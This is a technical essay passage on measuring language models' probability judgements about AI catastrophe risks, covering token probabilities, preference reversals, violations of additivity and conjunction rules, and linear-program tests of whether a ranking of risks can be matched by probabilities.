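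The English sentences came in sets of five that differed by one word. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the..." could end in five ways:

- doctor: possible and typical, and related to the topic
- patient: possible but atypical, and related
- guest: possible but atypical, and unrelated
- medication: impossible, but related
- stamp: impossible and unrelated

The impossible sentences all give a lifeless thing a role that only a living being can have. The Mandarin sentences varied the verb instead. For example, a student solves, hangs up, baffles or restrains a maths problem, and the last two are impossible.

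The researchers used 154 pairs of each kind in English and 57 in Mandarin. A model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. The table labels each type by its English ending and shows the lowest and highest scores among 40 models for English and 25 for Mandarin.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
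| doctor | stamp | 95–100% | 78–98% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% | 66–90% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% | not tested |
| patient | medication | 69–79% | not tested |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% | 47–69% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% | 22–50% |

In the last row, where the topic favors the impossible sentence, models gave that sentence the higher probability in 57% to 83% of English pairs and 50% to 78% of Mandarin pairs, depending on the model. Gemma 2 9B, a fairly capable model for its time, had the worst English result, and small BLOOM models did better. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most from 2024 or earlier.

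To see whether more training helps, the researchers tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved during training. They tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each at 20 points in training. For the largest model, the score on "doctor" against "medication" rose from 43% before training to 92% at the end, but the score on "guest" against "medication" fell from 46% to 29%. The model had learned which words belong together faster than it had learned which events are possible.

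The word lists are short and cover only one kind of impossibility. Some of the impossible sentences could also be read figuratively, although people rated them much less plausible than the possible ones. The researchers also found that more common words received higher probabilities, so word frequency accounts for some of the errors. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of topic, and it is another source of error when token probabilities are used to estimate likelihoods.

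### Why token probabilities depend on wording

The probability a model assigns to a sentence is its estimate of how likely those words are to come next in a text. This depends partly on how likely the event is, but also on how often people write about the subject and which words they use. For example, someone writing about the discovery of a cure will probably mention medication soon and is unlikely to mention a guest.

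A model also splits an event's probability among the different ways of describing it. Suppose a model continues "The first AI disaster was caused by" with "loss of control" 3% of the time and "a cyber attack" 2% of the time, so loss of control seems to rank higher. If it also continues with "hackers" 2% of the time and "a hack" 1%, the three descriptions of a cyber attack add up to 5%, and the order changes. Nobody can list every description, so the total remains uncertain.

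Questions with fixed answers avoid most of this problem. If the model has to reply "true" or "false" to a statement about each risk, the answer words are the same every time, and a general tendency to say "true" affects all risks alike. Wang and colleagues compared token probabilities obtained this way from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with probabilities that GPT-4o and a larger DeepSeek model stated directly. On one dataset, the token probabilities agreed better with the reference ratings than either set of stated numbers did (a correlation of 0.84 against 0.76 and 0.80). On another, they agreed much less well (0.56 against 0.78 and 0.76). These results show that the token method's success varies widely with the material, but they don't settle which method is better, because the methods used different models.

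A model's explicit answers can also confuse the likelihood of a phrase with the likelihood of the event it describes. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that gpt-oss-20b, when asked which number "almost certain" stands for, sometimes answered 1 out of 100, explaining that the exact phrase in the prompt would rarely occur in ordinary text.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that two ways of asking people about the same options can produce opposite orders. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people a choice between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90. Many people chose the first but named a higher selling price for the second.

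A preregistered but not yet reviewed experiment with 28 pairs of gambles found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each choice and each price came from a separate conversation, with ten repeats.

Let p be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble, and q the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble has the higher price, with ties counted as half. The inconsistency rate is the chance that a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree:

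p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If a model chooses the safer gamble 90% of the time but prices it higher only 40% of the time, the disagreement rate is 0.54 + 0.04, or 58%. Some of this could be noise, since a model with both shares at 70% has a rate of 42% even though its choices and prices favor the safer gamble equally often. The experiment therefore also used the absolute difference between the two shares, which is the smallest disagreement rate they allow. This difference is 50 percentage points in the first example and zero in the second.

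With the lowest reasoning settings, the average inconsistency rate was 48.4% and the smallest possible disagreement was 34.2%. The highest settings lowered them to 30.7% and 27.1%. Chance could produce part of this. By a rough calculation, a model that chose and priced at random would score 50% on the first measure and, with only ten repeats, about 16% on the second. But random answers would not favour one direction, and at the lowest settings 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points came from choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher, as people do. Inconsistency was low when one gamble was clearly better than the other.

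The prompts stated all the probabilities, so these reversals come from how models weigh a probability against a prize, not from how they estimate it. They may occur because choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the amount. Questions about AI risks can also mix likelihood with severity. A model asked how much to spend on preventing each risk may put loss of control first because it could be so harmful, even if it ranks a cyber attack as more likely. Asking about budgets, insurance prices or levels of concern is therefore a poor substitute for asking about likelihood.

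The same formula works for likelihood judgements. Let p be the share of direct comparisons in which the model ranks b above a, and q the share of pairs of separately stated probabilities in which b has the higher number. A large difference between p and q means the model gives different orders through the two methods, and more repeats will not remove that difference.

### From numbers to words and back

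Many reports describe risks in words such as "unlikely", so an analyst may want to translate a model's words into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that people and 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, give to eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave somewhat higher numbers to all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Someone who reads that a risk is "unlikely" may therefore imagine a lower probability than the number the model gives that word.

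A second test checked whether a model's translations between numbers and words agree in both directions. The model received a number between 0 and 100 and named a fitting word or phrase. In a new conversation, it turned that answer back into a number. The average difference between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama3 8B. A model that always returned 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average, and four of the 19 models did worse than that.

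Converting probabilities to words and back inevitably loses some information, because a model uses fewer words than there are numbers. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different values in 150 trials. For rare risks, the conversion loses nearly all the information of interest. A model could reasonably call both a 0.01% risk and a 1% risk "very unlikely", and converting that phrase back to a number gives the same result for both.

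### Which method suits which purpose

Stated probabilities are the natural input to a risk model, because neither comparisons nor words give a magnitude. The experiments with rivers and short passages also suggest that stated numbers order items no worse than comparisons do, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. The answer format needs to allow very small values, and each question needs to be asked several times because single answers vary a lot in Kauk's results.

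Numbers given for single risks always form an order within one run, so they can't reveal the cycles that comparisons can. This makes them look more coherent than comparisons, though they are no better founded. Direct comparisons are more useful for checking the numbers and for separating risks that received the same rounded value. They work best for events that share a context. Presenting each pair in both orders, and asking for both the more and the less likely event, exposes some of the system's shortcuts.

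Token probabilities are useful for measuring how firmly a model prefers one fixed answer to another, because a single reading replaces repeated questions. An analyst should not use the probability of a sentence describing a catastrophe to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Verbal likelihood terms are for readers, ideally next to the numbers they stand for, and should not be used as a step between a model's judgement and a calculation.

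If comparisons and stated numbers still give opposite orders for two risks after many repeats, averaging the two results would hide the conflict. The analyst can run the risk model once with each order. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the phrasing of the question.

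## Scenarios and their parts: when a model breaks the rules for combining events

Analysts often break a catastrophe into causes, steps or conditions, ask a model for the probability of each part, and combine the answers. Slight inconsistencies in the answers can then add up to a badly wrong total.

### Four rules for related events

Coherent probabilities obey four rules, shown here with the five risks:

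- Detail: a detailed scenario cannot be likelier than its outline. "Loss of control (c), after the AI system copies itself to outside servers" cannot be likelier than loss of control. Psychologists call a breach of this rule a conjunction error. Thresholds work the same way, so an incident with at least 10,000 deaths cannot be likelier than one with at least 1,000.
- Equivalence: two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, for example "at least 1,000 deaths" and "a death toll of four figures or more".
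- Addition: exclusive parts add up to the whole. The probability of "any of the five risks" is the sum of the probabilities of a, b, c, d and e.
- Averaging: the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose an AI treaty has a 20% chance of coming into force, and loss of control has a probability of 0.1% with the treaty and 0.3% without it. The total is 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or 0.26%. Textbooks call this the law of total probability.

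The detail and equivalence rules apply unchanged to a likelihood ranking. The additivity axiom is the version of the addition rule for comparisons without numbers. The averaging rule needs numbers because it multiplies probabilities.

### Three labels that add up to 1.14

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe introduced Jev, a model built for software that acts on probabilities. Jev is a typed-decision model, which answers a question of a declared type with probabilities instead of text. For a yes/no question it returns the probability of "yes", and for a choice question it returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe says it trained Jev to make calibrated decisions. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Calibration is an average over many cases, so it doesn't guarantee that the model's answers about any one case are consistent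 with each other.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) checked this on 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For 100 items, Jev read two sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. For the other 60, it read passages from medical research and judged whether they supported a yes, a no or neither. The researchers asked ten questions about each item. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The remaining question asked which of the three applied. Every question stated that exactly one label was correct.

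Jev judged each item's three labels in separate questions. The probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. When a question joined two labels with "or", Jev gave "X or Y" a probability 0.137 lower, on average, than the sum of its separate answers for X and Y, although the two should be equal. Chance variation can't explain errors of this size, because Jev's answers to an identical question differed by only 0.012 on average.

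The comparison model, Qwen3.8-27B, behaved differently, and its errors depended on the elicitation method. When probabilities were taken from the "yes" and "no" tokens, those for the three labels summed to only 0.71 on average. The token probabilities also put both a statement and its negation below 50% in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model stated its probabilities as numbers, the average for a label was within 0.01 of a third, which makes an average sum of about 1.03.

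None of these labels was a rare event, so the 14% overcount does not carry over to the five risks. Jev's errors were much smaller when it was confident. The probabilities of a label and its negation summed to about 1.13 when the label's probability was near 50%, but to about 1.01 when it was close to zero or one. Even so, an excess of one percentage point is ten times the size of a 0.1% risk. Jev also gives only two decimal places, and none of its 4,320 yes/no answers in the audit fell below 0.01. If 0.01 is a general minimum, the five risks would receive at least 5% in total when asked about separately, even if "any of the five" received 1%.

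### Why the parts can outweigh the whole

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain similar errors in people. In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and its judged probability is

support for the description / (support for the description + support for the alternative)

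A vague alternative such as "some other cause" brings less to mind than a list of the other causes would.

Suppose three labels each have a support of 1. When someone judges one of them, the alternative is "not this label", which should have a support of 2. If it has only 1.63, because some of the evidence does not come to mind, the label gets a probability of 1 / 2.63, or 38%. The three probabilities then add up to 1.14, like Jev's, because 1.63 was chosen to match that total. With only two possibilities, each is the other's alternative, so the theory predicts that their probabilities will sum to about one.

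Support theory also predicts that an event seems more likely when its parts are named, so "biological misuse or a cyber attack" should get a higher probability than a general term for the same event. Li and colleagues found instead that Jev and Qwen (measured by its token probabilities) both gave "X or Y" a lower probability than "not Z", although the two phrases described the same event. Jev therefore fits the theory's prediction about separate parts but not its prediction about descriptions.

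An older experiment suggests another explanation. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about the weather and half about politics and society. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The size of the error depended on the balance of plus and minus terms. Sums with as many pluses as minuses came out close to zero, sums with one extra plus came out too high, and sums with two extra pluses were off by about twice as much. People show the same pattern. Larger models made smaller errors, but none of the four models was coherent.

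These models are long out of date, but the explanation that Zhu and Griffiths favour is still useful. It treats each answer as a compromise between an underlying, coherent probability and 50%:

stated probability = (1 − w) × underlying probability + w × 50%

The weight w reflects how strongly a prior belief centred on 50% affects the answer. In this model, every answer includes an extra w/2, and these extras cancel only if a sum adds as many answers as it subtracts. A rival model, in which the errors come from random noise in the judgement, explains the results about as well.

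Jev's averages fit the formula closely. With w at 0.28, three labels should sum to 1.14, and "X or Y" should fall 0.14 short of the sum of its parts. Li and colleagues measured a shortfall of 0.137. But the same w would keep every answer between 14% and 86%, and Jev's answers were often more extreme. It would also make a label and its negation sum to exactly 1, but they summed to 1.054. At best, the pull towards 50% varies between items and is stronger when Jev is unsure.

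### Five risks at 0.5% each

Suppose a model gives "any of the five risks" a probability of 1%, and in separate conversations gives each of the five 0.5%. The parts add up to 2.5%. No probability function fits all six answers, and an analyst could repair them in several ways:

| Repair | Each risk | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the total and scale down the parts | 0.2% | 1% |
| Keep the parts and raise the total | 0.5% | 2.5% |
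| Remove a pull towards 50% | 0.126% | 0.63% |

The last row uses the compromise formula with a w of 0.75%, which reproduces all six answers exactly. Such a small weight is enough because 50% is so much larger than the risks. If the answers really are pulled toward 50%, the true judgement about the total is lower than both the 1% and the 2.5%.

The repaired totals differ by a factor of four, and we can't tell from the six answers alone which is right. The problem grows with the number of parts. If the model divided the same underlying 0.63% among twenty equal risks, with the same pull on each answer, its separate answers would add up to about 8%.

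All three repairs preserve the order of single risks, so a ranking of a to e is safer to rely on here than the numbers. The repairs do not necessarily preserve the order of groups of risks.

### Splitting misuse and not loss of control

In an invented example, an analyst wants to know whether misuse, meaning biological misuse (a) or a cyber attack (b), is more likely than loss of control (c). The model's underlying probabilities are 0.4% for misuse and 0.6% for loss of control, and every answer it gives is about 0.4 percentage points too high. Loss of control can also be split, for instance into cases where an AI system seeks power and cases where it malfunctions.

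| What the analyst asks about | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Two whole categories | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Misuse in two parts | 0.6% + 0.6% = 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Both in two parts | 0.6% + 0.6% = 1.2% | 0.7% + 0.7% = 1.4% |

Splitting only misuse reverses the ranking, although the model's underlying judgement is the same in every row. Whoever draws up the list of risks can therefore determine the ranking unintentionally. For example, Kauk's four causes put all malicious use under one heading, while the five risks divide it between biological misuse and cyber attacks. Adding up separate answers would favour misuse under the five-risk list.

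The simplest precaution is to ask about whole categories, or to split both sides into the same number of parts. An analyst can also ask a choice question that lists every category, since its probabilities always sum to one. Rescaling separate yes/no answers doesn't give the same result. Jev's yes/no and choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average, and by 0.096 after Li and colleagues rescaled the yes/no answers to sum to one.

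### Passing the famous test

In the best-known demonstration of the conjunction error, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

Recent language models rarely make conjunction errors. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models and found no such errors in Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6, a rate of 5% in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 10% in Mistral Large. The same models did much worse on dose–response questions, in which the evidence for an outcome gets stronger or weaker over four steps and the probability should rise or fall with it. In English, 27.8% to 33.3% of the comparisons went the wrong way. The rate reached 47% for Gemini in Japanese.

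A dose–response question about the five risks might describe an AI company with 100 safety staff, then 50, then 10, then none. Other things being equal, loss of control should not become less likely as the number falls.

Success on one test did not predict success on the other. Mistral Large made the most conjunction errors and the fewest dose–response errors, while Gemini and Sonnet made no conjunction errors and the most dose–response errors. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training teaches a one-step rule more easily than consistent updating over four steps. The wording of the conjunction test may also help, because "bank teller" appears inside "bank teller active in the feminist movement", so a model can apply the rule without estimating anything. The model has probably also read many discussions of the Linda problem. In the dose–response test, it has to weigh the evidence to order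 four levels of safety staffing.

Noise could also produce part of the difference. Suppose each answer varies by about 4 percentage points between runs, as in Kauk's results. If a model's underlying probabilities are 60% for an outline and 30% for a detailed scenario, this noise will almost never reverse their order. If two steps of a dose–response question differ by only 3 points, it will reverse them about 30% of the time. As with cycles, asking the questions repeatedly would separate noise from real reversals.

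A reversal is also weaker proof of incoherence than a conjunction error, because dose–response order depends on what the evidence means. For example, a company might have no safety staff because it has stopped all risky work. OptimismBench also uses a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, which is too coarse for very rare events.

The main part of OptimismBench tests the addition rule by asking for the probability that a plan succeeds and, separately, that it fails. For 14 of 16 models, the two answers summed to more than 100%, by an average of 4.2 to 16.6 percentage points. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the sum fell short of 100% by 5.1 and 7.7 points. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive excess as optimism. But overrating failure produces the same excess as overrating success, so the excess alone shows only that a model's answers break the addition rule.

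### Separate chats and a single chat

In the experiments that asked questions separately, a model could not see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how much this matters. It took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and added variants to test three rules with ten scenarios each. The equivalence test compared two wordings of one event. The monotonicity test, which applied the detail rule to thresholds, used six thresholds in order. The normalisation test required the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to one.

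The researchers put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. For nearly every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios when the questions were asked in separate chats. In a single chat, where the models could see their earlier answers, Gemini failed in 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in 1. Qwen also failed much less often.

These examples come from separate chats with Gemini:

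| Rule | Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of Donbass | 80% |
| Normalisation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan | 35% | China does not | 88% |
| Equivalence | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% |

The India–Pakistan question is the closest to a rare catastrophe. Rewording it more than tripled Gemini's probability but halved Gemma's, from 20% to 10%, so the new wording did not raise the probability for every model.

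The failure rates are hard to interpret because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small. Answers of 30% and 31% to equivalent questions counted as a failure, as did a single inconsistency across six thresholds. A model that gave slightly different answers to identical questions would therefore fail often, even if it weren't sensitive to wording. Some "equivalent" questions also differed in meaning. For example, a court can temporarily block restrictions on postal voting without striking them down.

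Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a stable set of probabilities that persists between chats. The single-chat results support the claim that the models can apply the rules. But coherence within a single chat is weak evidence of a settled judgement, because a model that has just given 35% for a blockade only has to subtract to give 65% for no blockade.

The order of questions could then determine the result. In the five-risk example, a model that first gives 1% to "any of the five" can divide that 1% among the risks. In another chat, it might first give each risk 0.5% and then add them up to 2.5%. Each chat would be coherent, but their totals would disagree. For a risk model, it is therefore worth measuring the inconsistency in separate chats first, and using a single chat, repeated with the questions in several orders, only to get a usable set of numbers.

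A shared context does not always make a model's answers more coherent. Jev's were no more coherent when Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item in one request.

### Totals built from conditions

The averaging rule matters whenever a scenario depends on something unknown, such as whether a treaty holds or an attacker is competent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on this rule. In one item, three news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate conversations, a model estimated the chance of closure, the chance that one of the newspapers was careful, and the chance of closure if that newspaper was careful and if it was careless. From the figures given in the item, the newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if it is and a 37.4% chance if it is not.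 The direct estimate of closure should match the weighted average of these two probabilities, which is 30.7%.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the average in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%. The mean gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points each. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, at 0.37.

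He kept the target probabilities between 10% and 90%, so the test included no rare events. If Haiku's mean gap stayed the same in log-odds for a rare risk, its two estimates would differ by a factor of about 1.45, such as 0.1% and 0.145%. It is unknown whether the gap would stay the same.

The models had little trouble with simple calculations where every number was given. They did worst on claims that combined several statements and came with evidence in words such as "usually". On these claims, the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. Risk scenarios are often like this, with several steps and no agreed figures for any of them.

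Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from persistent contradictions. Gemini and GLM 5.3 both had a mean gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's gaps persisted, with an estimated size of 0.28 after he removed the effect of wording, so asking again would not fix them. Their direction also varied by question, so no single correction would work. Longer reasoning did not help either. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens per answer and had a smaller mean gap than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which used about 16,900.

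Because the right answers were known, Potash could compare incoherence with error. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a gap of at most 0.1. He points out that this relationship is partly mechanical, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

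The gap between the two estimates does not show which one to trust. When they were far apart, the worse one was usually the direct answer for Gemini, but the average built from the parts for Haiku and DeepSeek. Over all the questions, breaking a scenario into conditions did not generally make the estimate more accurate, since the average was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

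Checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent is useful for catastrophes because it can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model's direct estimate of the probability of loss of control is 0.1%, but its answers about a treaty imply 0.4%. Whatever the correct probability is, at least one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of about two or more. A small gap doesn't show that the figures are accurate, since both could be wrong by similar amounts.

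## A ranking of five risks that no probabilities can match

The inconsistencies in the previous sections all broke a simple rule, such as transitivity or the rule that exclusive parts add up to the whole. But a ranking can obey all of de Finetti's axioms and still fit no probability function. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published an example with only five possibilities in 1959.

According to *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005), de Finetti at first avoided the problem by allowing comparisons with an unlimited supply of extra, equally likely events, much like the coin tosses in the first section. In 1949 the mathematician George Polya argued that numbers should play little part in modelling belief. De Finetti replied by dropping the extra events and conjecturing that his axioms were enough on their own.

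### Four judgements

Suppose a researcher asks a model to compare groups of the five risks, and its answers include the four in this table. Each row gives the group the model judges less likely and the group it judges more likely.

| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| military use (d) | biological misuse or loss of control (a, c) |
| a cyber attack or loss of control (b, c) | biological misuse or military use (a, d) |
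| biological misuse or an accident (a, e) | loss of control or military use (c, d) |
| biological misuse, loss of control or military use (a, c, d) | a cyber attack or an accident (b, e) |

None of these answers looks odd, and any three of them are compatible. If a probability function p matched all four, it would satisfy

p(d) < p(a) + p(c)

p(b) + p(c) < p(a) + p(d)

p(a) + p(e) < p(c) + p(d)

p(a) + p(c) + p(d) < p(b) + p(e)

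The left sides and the right sides both add up to 2p(a) + p(b) + 2p(c) + 2p(d) + p(e), so the inequalities together would require this total to be smaller than itself. No probabilities can satisfy them all, however small or large the risks are.

*The Logic of Qualitative Probability* (Delgrande, Renne and Sack, 2019) gives this example with different labels and the judgements in the same direction as here. Snow reverses all four judgements, and no probabilities can match that version either, for the same reason.

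Snow also shows the problem without using probabilities. If we ask the model to pick one group from each row so that as many of its picks as possible come true, it picks the four groups on the right. If the first incident is biological misuse, two of its picks come true, but so do two of the groups it rejected. The counts are also two and two for loss of control and for military use, one and one for a cyber attack and for an accident, and zero and zero if no incident happens. So the four picks are certain to do exactly as well as the four rejected groups, even though the model thought each pick was better than its alternative.

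### Why the axioms do not catch it

It remains to show that the four judgements can belong to a complete ranking that satisfies every axiom. Give the risks these weights:

| a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The ranking orders groups by their total weight. Among groups that don't overlap, this produces exactly four ties, which are the four rows of the first table: 7 against 7, 10 against 10, 11 against 11 and 14 against 14. The model's judgement breaks each tie. When two overlapping groups have the same weight, removing the risks they share always leaves one of these four pairs, and the groups take that pair's order. For example, {b, d} and {a, b, c} both weigh 13. Removing b leaves d and {a, c}, and d ranks lower, so {b, d} ranks below {a, b, c}.

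The lower half of the resulting ranking, with the impossible event first, is

∅ ≺ a ≺ c ≺ b ≺ d ≺ ac ≺ e ≺ ab ≺ bc ≺ ad ≺ ae ≺ cd ≺ ce ≺ bd ≺ abc ≺ acd

Here "ac" is short for {a, c}, and ≺ means "is less likely than". The next group up is {b, e}, and the upper half continues with the complements of these groups in reverse order.

The ranking is complete, because the rule orders every pair. Nothing ranks below the impossible event. Transitivity holds because no weight belongs to more than two groups, so breaking a tie only decides which of two neighbours comes first and can't create a cycle. Additivity holds because adding the same risk to both sides raises both weights equally and doesn't change the unshared risks.

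The running example has a sixth possibility, n, that no such incident happens. We can extend the ranking to include n by placing every group that contains n above every group that doesn't, and comparing two groups that both contain n by removing it from each. All the axioms still hold. This amounts to giving n a very large weight, such as 27,972, which makes the combined risk 28 parts in 28,000, or 0.1%. The contradiction can therefore occur among very rare events without affecting the rest of the ranking.

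The contradiction is also easy to miss. The weights agree with every judgement in the ranking except the four, which they turn into ties, so a contradiction can come only from those four together. If an experimenter asks for 89 of the 90 comparisons among the five risks and leaves out one of the four, some probability function will fit all the answers. If the experimenter asks for a random half of the 90, the chance of including all four is about 6%.

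### A cycle among differences

Snow explains the contradiction by looking at how far apart events are. If {a, c} is likelier than d, then a is worth more than the amount by which d exceeds c. Reading the other three judgements in the same way gives a chain:

- a is worth more than the lead of d over c.
- The lead of d over c is larger than the lead of b over a.
- The lead of b over a is larger than the lead of {c, d} over e.
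- The lead of {c, d} over e is worth more than a.

So the model's ranking of events has no cycle, but it implies a ranking of differences that has one. With the weights above, all four differences equal 3. Snow proposes an axiom requiring these differences to have a transitive order. The axiom implies additivity and rules out this example, and every representable ranking satisfies it.

### Scott's condition

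In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a simpler form of the condition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had found to be missing. It applies to two equally long lists of events, which may include repeats, when each elementary possibility belongs to as many events in the first list as in the second. If each event in the first list except the last is at least as likely as its partner in the second, then the last event in the first list can't be more likely than its partner.

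In symbols, let 1_A be the function that equals 1 for the possibilities in A and 0 for the others. The condition is:

if 1_{A₁} + … + 1_{Aₘ} = 1_{B₁} + … + 1_{Bₘ} and Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i < m, then Bₘ ≽ Aₘ.

A complete ranking of finitely many possibilities is representable exactly when it satisfies this condition for every m, ranks nothing below the impossible event, and ranks the certain event above the impossible one. It is simple to show that a representable ranking must satisfy the condition. Each possibility appears equally often in the two lists, so the lists' probabilities have the same sum. The sums would differ if every comparison favoured the first list and at least one did so strictly.

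Two of de Finetti's axioms, transitivity and additivity, are special cases. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, derives transitivity from the lists A, B, C and B, C, A, which contain the same possibilities. Additivity follows from the lists X, Y ∪ Z and Y, X ∪ Z, where Z overlaps with neither X nor Y. The four judgements violate the case m = 4.

Any full ranking of four or fewer possibilities and their groups that satisfies de Finetti's axioms has probabilities to match. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, states this for rankings without ties. The result applies to Kauk's four causes of an AI catastrophe if the model ranks "no catastrophe" above all four together, because that possibility can then be ignored, as n was above.

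With more possibilities, the contradictions can involve more comparisons. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) reports that for five possibilities, checking sets of up to four different comparisons is enough to find any contradiction. For six possibilities, Slinko's survey puts the limit at five comparisons. For seven, it describes a ranking in which any six comparisons fit some probability function but a certain set of seven does not. One of those seven must be counted twice for the two sides to balance.

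Suppes thought Scott's condition was impractical as a theory of anyone's beliefs because it concerns lists of any length, whereas transitivity concerns only three events at a time. In unpublished experiments, he found that just ten elementary possibilities gave an impressive number of comparisons. Even for the five risks, there are about 2.6 million ways to choose four of the 90 comparisons.

### Running the test with a linear program

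Nobody has to search through those combinations one by one. Each comparison is a linear inequality, and a linear program, a standard method for solving many linear inequalities at once, can check them together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each elementary possibility an unknown weight of at least zero.
2. Write each judgement "X is more likely than Y" as: the weight of X minus the weight of Y is at least 1. Write each tie as an equality.
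3. Ask the program for weights that satisfy all the conditions.
4. If it finds some, divide them by their total to get probabilities. If it finds none, read off the contradictory judgements.

Requiring a gap of at least 1 is harmless, because weights that satisfy the judgements with smaller gaps can always be scaled up until every gap is at least 1. It also avoids a problem with rare events, since solvers usually ignore errors of around a millionth and might treat two very small risks as equal if the program worked directly with probabilities.

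The fourth step works because of a theorem about linear inequalities. As Ibeling and colleagues explain, a system like this one has no solution only if there is a certificate of infeasibility. This is a set of whole numbers, one for each judgement, giving how many times to count it so that the judgements add up to an impossibility. The certificate corresponds to a pair of lists that violate Scott's condition. Here, it counts each of the four judgements once. When they are added, everything on the left cancels, leaving 0 ≥ 4.

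A researcher can use the same program when many comparisons are missing, since it needs only the answers the model gave. It can also show which unasked comparisons follow from those answers. If adding "e is at least as likely as a" leaves the program with no solution, the existing answers already imply that a is likelier than e, so the researcher need not ask.

The first section reported that deciding whether probabilities fit a set of comparisons is NP-complete. That result concerns events described as logical combinations of statements. Ten statements can combine into 1,024 elementary possibilities, each with its own unknown weight, and the number doubles with every further statement. For five or ten exclusive risks listed in advance, the program is small and quick. (The next section uses a linear program for probabilities that a model has stated as numbers.)

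If a complete ranking without ties has a contradictory set of three or fewer comparisons, it breaks one of de Finetti's axioms. If its smallest contradictory set has four or more, it is the kind of ranking that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg discovered.

### How much a representable ranking leaves open

When the program finds probabilities, they are one of infinitely many solutions. The same program can find the lowest and highest probabilities that the ranking allows for any event.

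In the first section's example, a cyber attack accounts for 40% of the total risk, biological misuse 25%, military use 16%, loss of control 11% and an accident 8%. If we know only the order of the five single risks, the share of a cyber attack could be anything from 20%, if all five are nearly equal, to almost 100%. If we also know how the model ranks all the groups, the range shrinks to between 37.5% and 42.9%. Asking about groups is therefore worthwhile even if the model never contradicts itself.

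The share of the least likely risk, an accident, remains much less certain. Even the full ranking allows it to be anywhere between zero and 12.5%. An accident could be a third or a millionth as likely as a cyber attack without changing any comparison among the five risks.

The first section showed that even the full ranking hardly limits the size of the total. Here a cyber attack can have any probability from just above zero to about 21%.

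### Coin tosses as a scale

Reference events remove much of this freedom. Suppose a model ranks a cyber attack as less likely than 13 heads in a row but more likely than 14. The probability of 13 heads is 1 in 8,192 and that of 14 is 1 in 16,384, so the ranking puts the probability of the cyber attack between about 0.006% and 0.012%.

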